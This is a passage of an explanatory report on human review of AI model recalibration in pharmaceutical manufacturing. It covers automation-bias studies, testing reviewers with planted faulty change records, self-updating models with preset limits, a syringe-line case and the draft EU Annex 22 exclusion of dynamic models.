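| AI alone | 92.9 | – | – |

Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the AI did alone, more because they ignored correct warnings than because of automation bias. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only about five images, two of which were missed defects. These workers missed five defects on average, so they must have passed about three that the AI had flagged.

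Heat maps don't always help. In the same team's experiment with 113 radiologists, those who saw heat maps agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, while those without heat maps overruled 57.7%. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) found that neither accurate nor faulty explanations significantly affected people's accuracy or trust. A plant that gives its reviewers explanations, including comparisons between model versions, should check that the explanations improve decisions.

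*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which automation bias was much stronger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a working system might be wrong less often, so the effect could be smaller in practice.

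People find some errors much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. By analogy, a quality reviewer would probably notice a mistyped parameter more often than they would notice that a data scientist had tested a model on its own training samples.

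Some of those workers had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a figure. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A quality unit creates a similar imbalance if it requires a signature to approve a model version but a written explanation to reject one. It could require written reasons for both decisions.

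Background knowledge may help reviewers when a model is wrong. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looking for defects in video games did worse when the AI was wrong, but detailed information about the game reduced some of the harm. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), researchers haven't settled whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, so it is unclear whether urgent recalibrations get poorer reviews.

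Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking default court judgments followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its help improved their accuracy overall. Quality staff know the process and have to sign for the result, so they probably do better than the online workers.

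But even experienced operators may look less carefully or less often once a machine also inspects the product. Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) installed an AI inspection system at a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory (*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*). Operators then looked at the product 82% less often, and the factory cut the station's operators from three to one. The defect detector was about 85% accurate. The team accepted this because an operator would check every area it flagged, and most of its errors were false alarms. However, an operator who checks only flagged areas won't find defects the detector missed, and the team didn't measure whether more defects got through.

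### A mistake no single review could reveal

A careful reviewer can still approve a wrong output if it looks reasonable on its own. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gave an example in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. His client, a European drug maker, had built the incident classifier described earlier. The classifier read a report of a deviation (a departure from approved procedure), asked the person who filed it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and corrective actions.

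The classifier relied on words it had learned from the sterile plant's reports, such as "sterile". Reports from a packaging site didn't contain those words, so the classifier rated the deviations low or medium, although some should have been high. Quality staff approved all the ratings until a periodic review sorted several months of them by site.

Suppose, for illustration, that one deviation in ten at the packaging site is high-risk. A single medium rating would not be suspicious, because nine out of ten deviations deserve a rating of medium or lower. But the chance of 40 deviations in a row without a high-risk one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

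Bhandari doesn't name the client or say how many deviations were involved, so we can't tell from this case how common such failures are. But the same thing could easily happen with model changes. If a laboratory starts using a weak reference standard like the one described earlier, every model that staff check against the laboratory's results will appear to read about 3 points low. If a different person reviews each model, each reviewer may approve a plausible 3-point correction. Someone who compares the records will see that, say, five models appeared to go wrong in the same week, and will suspect the laboratory.

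The quality unit should review its approvals together every few months, sorted by site, supplier and laboratory. This review finds errors late, so it can't replace the check before release.

### Less testing in exchange for a monitored person

Two clauses of draft Annex 22 apply when a model gives input to a human operator's decision and the company has put less effort into testing the model because the operator makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3 of PIC/S's text, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibility, and the company should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process".

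Under clause 10.5, the company should keep records of this process. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model, someone may have to review or test every output. Bhandari describes this as a trade in which the company can test the model less if it makes the person a documented, monitored part of the process. He considers the monitoring harder, since companies routinely validate software but seldom have to prove that a human reviewer is consistent.

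A company that makes this trade without measuring the operator doesn't know how good its inspection is. Suppose an inspection network finds 90% of cracked vials, and a person then looks at every vial it accepts. (These figures are invented.) If the person finds 65% of the remaining cracks, the two together miss

10% × 35% = 3.5%

of cracked vials. If the person trusts the network and finds only 20% of those cracks, they miss 8%. The plant would have the same procedure, training records and signatures in both cases.

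The clauses matter for recalibration even though they don't mention the quality unit's approval of a new version. A retrained network makes different mistakes, so an operator who caught the old version's errors may not catch the new one's. A company that used clause 3.3 to justify lighter testing should measure its operators' performance again after each retraining, although PIC/S doesn't say this explicitly. It also doesn't say how much testing a company may skip or how consistent the operator has to be. For its 2026 workshop on the annex, EMA asked experts what human oversight companies still need when adaptive or generative models have automatic safeguards, and whether that oversight is sufficient.

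### Testing reviewers with planted faults

Vial inspectors already take tests that include units with known defects. Typical test kits contain 300 to 500 units, 30 to 50 of them defective, and new inspectors should pass three times in a row, according to Shabushnig (2022), in *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products*. Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, recommend that new inspectors find every critical defect and wrongly reject no more than a set share of good units, such as 5% to 10%. Inspectors should requalify at least once a year.

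A quality unit could test its reviewers with change records that contain a known fault. For the blend model, a faulty record might show 1.5 added to b₀ instead of subtracted, or the ten correction samples reused in the final test. The test should also include sound records, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring AI users in general in a similar way, by how often they correct deliberately flawed suggestions.

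Suppose the plant plants 20 faults, and its reviewers catch 16. The results, all invented, might look like this:

| Type of fault | Planted | Caught | Share caught (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as a wrong sign | 8 | 8 | 100 | 63 to 100 |
| Faulty reasoning, such as reused test samples | 12 | 8 | 67 | 35 to 90 |
| All | 20 | 16 | 80 | 56 to 94 |

If reviewers catch 16 out of 20 faults in a test, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run catch rate runs from 56% to 94%. The interval is wide because luck has a large effect on small tests. A reviewer who catches 56% of faults in the long run would still catch 16 or more out of 20 about 2.5% of the time, and one who catches 94% would catch 16 or fewer about as rarely. The plant therefore can't tell whether its reviewers miss 6% of faults or 44%. If they caught 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between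 71% and 87%. Small tests also make it hard to detect improvement. If the score rose from 16 to 19 out of 20 after extra training, luck alone could produce a difference that large about one time in three.

Larger tests take a lot of work. If each record takes half a day to review, 20 faulty and 20 sound ones take 20 working days. Posset and colleagues say that vial kits usually contain only about 10% defective units, so that inspectors don't become too ready to reject. At that ratio, the plant would need 180 sound records for its 20 faulty ones. It could share records with other sites, or use a higher proportion of faulty records and accept that reviewers will be more suspicious than usual.

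Critics can fairly call these tests artificial. Reviewers may know they are being tested, and they are shown more faults than usual, limited to those the test designers thought of. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their workers saw more defects than they normally would. Shabushnig recommends testing vial inspectors at the end of a shift, when they are most tired, but Posset and colleagues doubt that this works because they think exam nerves counteract tiredness.

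These problems probably make the scores too high, so a good score is weak evidence that a reviewer catches faults in ordinary work. A bad score is more useful, because a reviewer who misses a fault while looking for one will probably miss it in ordinary work too. Scoring reviewers on real faults instead isn't practical. If the plant makes four model changes a year and one in ten is faulty, it will take 50 years to collect 20 faulty changes, and nobody will know about the ones that reviewers missed.

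A plant can test its reviewers more realistically by copying faults from its own past changes into fake records and occasionally giving a reviewer one without warning. Someone outside the review must know which record is fake and make sure the faulty version of the model never reaches the line. The plant should keep fake records separate from its official ones so no one later mistakes a test for a real change.

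### Second reviewers and routine records

Sadeghipour and Bugmann note that two people who inspect the same batch of vials tend to reject about the same number, but not exactly the same vials. A second reviewer can therefore catch some of what the first one missed. If each reviewer misses 20% of faulty changes and their misses are unrelated, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both.

Two similar reviewers would probably do worse than that. In the invented test, the reviewers caught every clerical fault but missed a third of the faults in reasoning, which made up 12 of the 20. If two reviewers share that weakness, both will miss

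12/20 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 6.7%

of faults. Pairing a process expert with a statistician should help more than pairing two people with the same training.

The second reviewer should also work without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the data scientist's conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on difficult questions, people who saw a model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. People who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern. In the worked example, the second reviewer could calculate the correction from the ten pairs of results before opening the data scientist's record to check whether it also gives −1.5.

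The plant should keep the reviewer's first answer as well as the final one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends this for doctors, because comparing the two answers shows how often a doctor changes a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result.

Two blind reviews also let the plant estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults over several years and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's faults. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all faults, the total is about 10 ÷ 2/3, or 15. The two lists contain 14 different faults, so both reviewers missed about one. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for both reviewers to find.

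Routine records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, an interview from November 2026, the consultant Brice Dreamer advises managers to pay attention when reviewers suddenly spend less time on reviews or stop making corrections. Either change could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking.

Approval rates are a weak measure of review quality when there are few model changes. If one change in ten is faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty changes and approve all the sound ones, there is about an 8% chance that they will approve 30 changes in a row. Review time is also a poor measure. The Siemens workers took about five seconds per image with or without heat maps, but those with heat maps found 93% of defects and those without found 82%.

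Reviewers can also behave differently when they are watched. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gained less from an AI's advice when others could see how much they relied on it. About a quarter of those who would otherwise have beaten the AI's 85% accuracy failed to do so. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that managers count rejections might reject a sound recalibration to look careful, which would leave a faulty model on the production line for longer. Managers would do better to use these figures to choose which reviews to repeat blind than to use them to rate individual reviewers.

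## Models that recalibrate themselves within set limits

A dynamic model updates itself during use, so nobody approves each new version. People can still control it by approving in advance a rule that sets when the software may change the model, how much it may change, and which test a new version must pass. European regulators have proposed keeping dynamic models out of critical uses, and industry groups want the regulators to allow such models under controls.

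### What starts an update

Müller and colleagues list four triggers for recalibration: a set period, a set number of new data points, a performance measure that crosses a threshold, and every new data point.

Retraining on a timer makes updates predictable, but the software will also retrain a model that is working well, perhaps on very little data. Retraining after a set number of new data points ensures that there is enough data, but the update comes late if the laboratory falls behind. If the software retrains only when performance crosses a threshold, it leaves a sound model alone apart from false alarms, but it acts only after the model has become less accurate. A company can also vary the schedule. On the syringe line that Müller and colleagues describe, the software can retrain more often when the plant brings in a new material supplier, because unfamiliar conditions are then more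 likely.

Updating after every data point is the fastest option, and Khuat and colleagues used it in their tests on cell cultures. But it leaves reviewers without a fixed version to test. Müller and colleagues recommend saving interim versions of such a model, but they accept that it may be impossible to trace exactly how the model behaved at a given time. A plant investigating a complaint might have to rebuild the model approximately from stored data.

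They also say that dynamic designs are generally feasible only if retraining needs no outside information. A network that inspects vials would usually fail this condition, because experts have to label the new images. The blend model in the worked example could meet it if the laboratory's results went straight into the software, but the model could not retrain faster than the laboratory produced those results.

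### Limits for the blend model

Suppose the plant lets software adjust version 1.1 of its blend model, in which b₀ is 10.9. (The figures are invented, and draft Annex 22 would rule out this arrangement.) The process expert proposes these limits and the quality unit approves them:

| Control | Setting |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model differs from the laboratory by an average of 0.5 points or more on the week's twenty samples |
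| Permitted change | b₀ only, by the average difference |
| Permitted range | b₀ between 9.9 and 11.9, within 1 point of version 1.1 |
| Acceptance test | On twenty fresh samples, the 90% interval for the remaining offset is within 1 point of zero, and the average offset is smaller than the current version's |
| Stop conditions | An average difference above 1 point; a correction that would take b₀ out of range; two failed candidates in a row; feeder weights and laboratory results more than 1 point apart |
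| Fallback | Version 1.1, with tighter blend limits of 97.2% and 102.8% |

The software corrects the model to the laboratory's results and not to the target, so a slipped feeder scale would not trigger a correction.

With a scatter of 1 point, the average of twenty differences has a standard error of 0.22. A sound model will therefore trigger an unnecessary correction in about 2.5% of weeks, or once every nine months. Most of these corrections would pass the first half of the acceptance test, because an error of just over half a point is within the 1-point limit. The comparison with the current version stops most of them, because an unnecessary correction has only about a one-in-ten chance of looking better on fresh samples.

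Suppose an ageing lamp makes the offset grow by 0.25 points a week. Ignoring scatter, the software lowers b₀ to 10.4 in week 2 and to 9.9 in week 4. In week 6 it would have to lower b₀ to 9.4, which is out of range, so it stops and alerts the process expert. The model has never read more than half a point high, whereas version 1.1 would by now read 1.5 points high.

A sudden fault is referred to people sooner. The second supplier's filler caused an offset of 1.5 points, which would almost certainly have triggered the 1-point stop condition at the first weekly check.

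The permitted range also limits the damage from a wrong correction. If the laboratory's reference standard were 0.8% weak, its results would be about 0.8 points too high, and the software would raise b₀ to match. The acceptance test would miss the mistake because it relies on the same laboratory, and the feeder weights would not differ enough from the laboratory results to stop the software. A 94% blend would pass about four times in ten, compared with one time in six with an accurate model. If the error pushed b₀ to the edge of the range, the blend would pass half the time. The quality unit can narrow the range if it considers that too risky, but staff will then have to step in more often.

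Returning to a frozen version can make predictions less accurate. In week 6 of the lamp example, version 1.1 is less accurate than the version the software has just stopped using, though after a weak laboratory standard it would be more accurate. The software can't detect which has happened, so the fallback has to be safe in both cases. With the tighter limits and an offset of 1.5 points, version 1.1 would pass a 94% blend only about one time in twenty. It would also reject about one in ten blends that were exactly on target, which gives the plant a reason to find the cause quickly.

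### What people still do

The updating rule needs testing as well as the model. According to Müller and colleagues, the ISPE guide to AI recommends tests aimed specifically at how a model learns. The blend plant could replay old data with faults added, such as a weak standard or a laboratory result paired with the wrong spectrum, and check whether the software stops when it should.

People also review the sequence of model versions periodically. Müller and colleagues want these reviews to focus on changes that add up over several versions. At the blend plant, the reviewer can check the list of b₀ values. A sound model would trigger two corrections within a given four weeks less than 1% of the time, so two corrections in the same direction, as in the lamp example, are a good reason to inspect the spectrometer in week 4 instead of waiting for the software to stop in week 6.

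For more complex models, reviewers can instead check whether an input that used to matter has lost its influence, or whether the five most important inputs have changed order. If a model has no true values to learn from, Müller and colleagues suggest comparing its outputs with those of earlier versions. They also want staff to understand how a model normally changes as it learns, so that staff can recognise a suspicious change.

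A breach leads to an ordinary investigation while the frozen version runs. The quality unit then decides whether the software may start updating again, and from which version.

Frequent updates also make it harder to keep reviewers qualified. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that a person is qualified only for a particular system, version and use, and that a company must reassess the qualification when any of these changes. Drapeau is writing about generative AI, but if a plant applied this principle strictly to a model that changes every few weeks, it would have to reassess its reviewers each time. The plant could instead qualify them for the whole permitted range by testing them on versions from its edges as well as its centre.

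### The syringe line

In the July/August 2026 issue of ISPE's magazine *Pharmaceutical Engineering*, Müller and colleagues describe dynamic software on a line that makes plastic syringes. The line runs day and night. It moulds the syringes, processes them further, inspects them at several automated stations, and packs them. Before the project, its scrap rate was sometimes high and its efficiency dropped at certain times.

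The software reads hundreds of rapidly changing signals from the machines and learns how the line behaves. It calculates new machine settings and passes them on only if they are within ranges that the company has validated or registered. Depending on the mode, the settings go to a person who accepts or rejects them, or directly to the machine's controller. The software also uses the incoming data to retrain its models.

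The company divided the work into stages:

- In stage 1, the software ran beside the existing process and only offered advice. Process experts could look at its suggestions, but troubleshooting was still officially manual. The company could compare the experts' decisions with the software's and estimate the savings before it paid for full validation.
- In stage 2, every recommendation went to an experienced person who accepted or rejected it. The company monitored the models' performance, sent trends to the staff in charge and used SHAP values to show how the models had changed between versions.
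- In stage 3, the company added an automatic procedure for updating the models. The software checks the input data, the range of possible outputs and the quality measures of each new model, and compares them with those of past models. A new model is eligible for the live system only if the process is within specification and the quality measures have improved.
- Stage 4 would be a fully closed loop for retraining, which Müller and colleagues leave to future work.

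The project therefore reached stage 3, but it is less clear how much people still did there. Müller and colleagues write that an eligible model is "considered for the live system", which could mean that the software installs it or that someone confirms it first. They also don't specify how much better a new model has to be. If any improvement counts, a new model that is no better than the old one will qualify about half the time by luck.

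The line kept its existing inspection of every syringe throughout the project. This is the strongest safeguard in the case, because the inspection stations don't depend on the models that choose the settings. If a bad update leads to misshapen syringes, the stations can reject them. The stations can detect only the faults they were built to detect, but the company had already validated them for that purpose.

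Müller and colleagues report that output rose by 5% and that variation in output fell by 30% across all shifts. Short stops, in which staff halt a machine for less than ten minutes to change its settings, also became less frequent, though the article gives no figure. The comparison appears to be with the same line before it had the software. The article reports no control line and doesn't give the length of either period or the stage at which the company measured the gains. A better batch of plastic, a new mould or closer attention from process experts could have contributed. It is also unclear whether the 30% refers to the variance or the standard deviation. If it refers to the variance, the standard deviation fell by only about 16%.

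A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with a frozen version of the same software. Müller and colleagues use the case to illustrate how dynamic models outperform static ones, but a static model could also have recommended settings within seconds, and that speed might account for much of the gain. The company could have measured what the updating added by alternating weeks with it switched on and off. Khuat and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for their cell cultures.

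Müller and colleagues favour dynamic systems and argue that excluding them can itself create risk. Müller's co-author Martin Heitmann represented ISPE at the regulators' 2026 workshop. The case is good evidence that a company can build and run such a system while leaving the inspection unchanged. It is weaker evidence for the size of the benefit, and it doesn't show that a model could safely update itself if it performed the inspection.

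### What draft Annex 22 excludes

The scope clause of PIC/S's draft covers only static models. It excludes dynamic models that "continuously and automatically learn and adapt", and PIC/S adds that these "should not be used in critical GMP applications". An application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

The draft allows recalibration under change control. Its glossary describes a static model as one whose parameters "have been finally set", but clause 10.1, on change control, covers "any change to the model itself", which would make little sense if a static model could never change. Version 1.1 of the blend model is still static because people built, tested and released it under change control.

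A model that updates itself automatically once a month doesn't learn "continuously", but it isn't static either, because it adapts during use. A cautious company would assume that the exclusion applies. If the software only prepares and tests a new version, and the quality unit releases it, the model on the line doesn't change between releases and should count as static.

The draft's wording leaves it unclear whether the syringe software is "critical". Müller and colleagues classify the software as having no direct impact on product quality, because the inspection stays in place. But they also list a direct impact on data integrity, because the software draws so much data from the machines that it could disturb other systems that keep production records. A literal reading of the draft would make the software critical for that reason alone, though the regulators were probably thinking of the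 model's output, not the load on the network.

### The regulators' caution and the industry's reply

PIC/S's draft gives no reason for excluding dynamic models. In its July 2025 notice, PIC/S said only that rapid technical change made it essential to keep GMP guidance clear, practical and relevant. Müller and colleagues attribute the exclusion to concern that a model could change without human verification and affect quality or patients.

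Drapeau explains more generally that validation lets a company rely on an earlier test because the current system is similar enough to the one tested, and change control identifies when that is no longer true. When a model changes itself, the earlier test becomes weaker evidence about the current system. The permitted range in the blend example is an attempt to solve this by testing in advance everything the model could become. That is practical when one number can move by 1 point either way, but far harder for a neural network with millions of parameters, because nobody can test every combination.

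In its October 2025 comments, ISPE wants the annex to allow dynamic models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use on the basis of risk. It argues that regulators should state what they expect of these models, including where people should intervene, instead of excluding them. It warns that this exclusion would hold back innovation, which is one of the European Commission's aims for the industry.

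ISPE also objects to dividing applications into critical and non-critical, because the ICH guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree. ISPE adds that the draft never explains what a "direct" impact is. The syringe case supports this complaint, since the software could be classed as either critical or non-critical under the case's own risk assessment.

IFPMA calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive. This particularly concerns IFPMA because the annexes to the EU guide are regulation rather than advice, and PIC/S could spread them to other countries. IFPMA considers self-updating models a future strength of AI and suggests that change management protocols might cover them by setting performance criteria for the updated versions in advance.

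A protocol of this kind could work for the blend model, whose limits are already written down. But protocols normally cover a particular planned change, and one for a self-updating model would also have to limit the total change over many updates. A protocol also settles only what a company must report to the authority that approved the medicine. Annex 22 governs how the plant operates, so its exclusion would still apply to an EU company with an approved protocol unless the regulators changed the annex.

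The industry's other main argument is that static models are risky too. Müller and colleagues note that a static model can drift away from the process it represents, and the lamp example supports this. However, a company can recalibrate a static model, so the fair comparison is between automatic updates and updates that a person must approve. If the software prepares and tests the correction and the quality unit approves it within a day, a slowly growing offset like the lamp's hardly changes in the meantime.

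The delay would matter if the relation between the signals and the product changed within hours, because people could not approve new versions fast enough. The case for a dynamic model is therefore strongest where the process changes quickly and an independent check examines every unit, and weakest where the model is itself the main check. IFPMA warns that automation bias may erode human oversight. This warning applies here too, since staff who rarely have to intervene may stop looking closely at how the model changes over successive versions.

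### The 2026 workshop and the annex's status

The inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency wrote the draft with PIC/S, while the FDA and the UK's medicines regulator observed. The roughly 1,300 comments on the draft cover the whole annex, so the total doesn't show how many people objected to the exclusion of dynamic models. According to EMA (2026), industry associations asked for a more flexible approach to AI in GMP at a meeting in February. The regulators replied that they were still listening and had no position on the requests.

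By May, the drafting group was considering a change of approach. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the group would decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety instead of its type. He distinguished deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, from probabilistic ones, which may not. A more lenient rule for probabilistic models wouldn't automatically extend to models that update themselves.

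The workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 covered both adaptive models and automatic safeguards. According to EMA's web page for the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how companies should validate them. It also asked how automatic safeguards could stay effective while the underlying model was being updated or retrained, and what evidence would justify relying on those safeguards. One question concerned high-risk uses where a fault would be hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. The blend model's weak laboratory standard is an example of such a fault.

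Besides asking about human oversight, EMA asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough, and whether the safeguards might sometimes take more effort than the model is worth. These questions suggest the agency was willing to consider exceptions but hadn't ruled out keeping some exclusions.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry representatives as leaders of all six topics. EFPIA's speakers led the sessions on adaptive models and on human oversight, and Heitmann led the one on validation. The agency also invited academics and other regulators, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Without the report, outsiders can't tell where the experts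 disagreed or which arguments persuaded the drafting group.

The timetable has also shifted. In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, list publication for early 2027. Both dates could be right if the Commission needs a few months to finish its work. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a consultation draft.

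The exclusion is therefore still only a proposal. In the meantime, a company could argue that an approved updating rule with a fixed range meets the 2011 Annex 11 requirement that changes follow a defined procedure. An inspector might disagree, and the final annex could soon make the argument useless. For a slowly drifting model like the one in the worked example, it is safer to let the software calculate and test each correction and have the quality unit release it.
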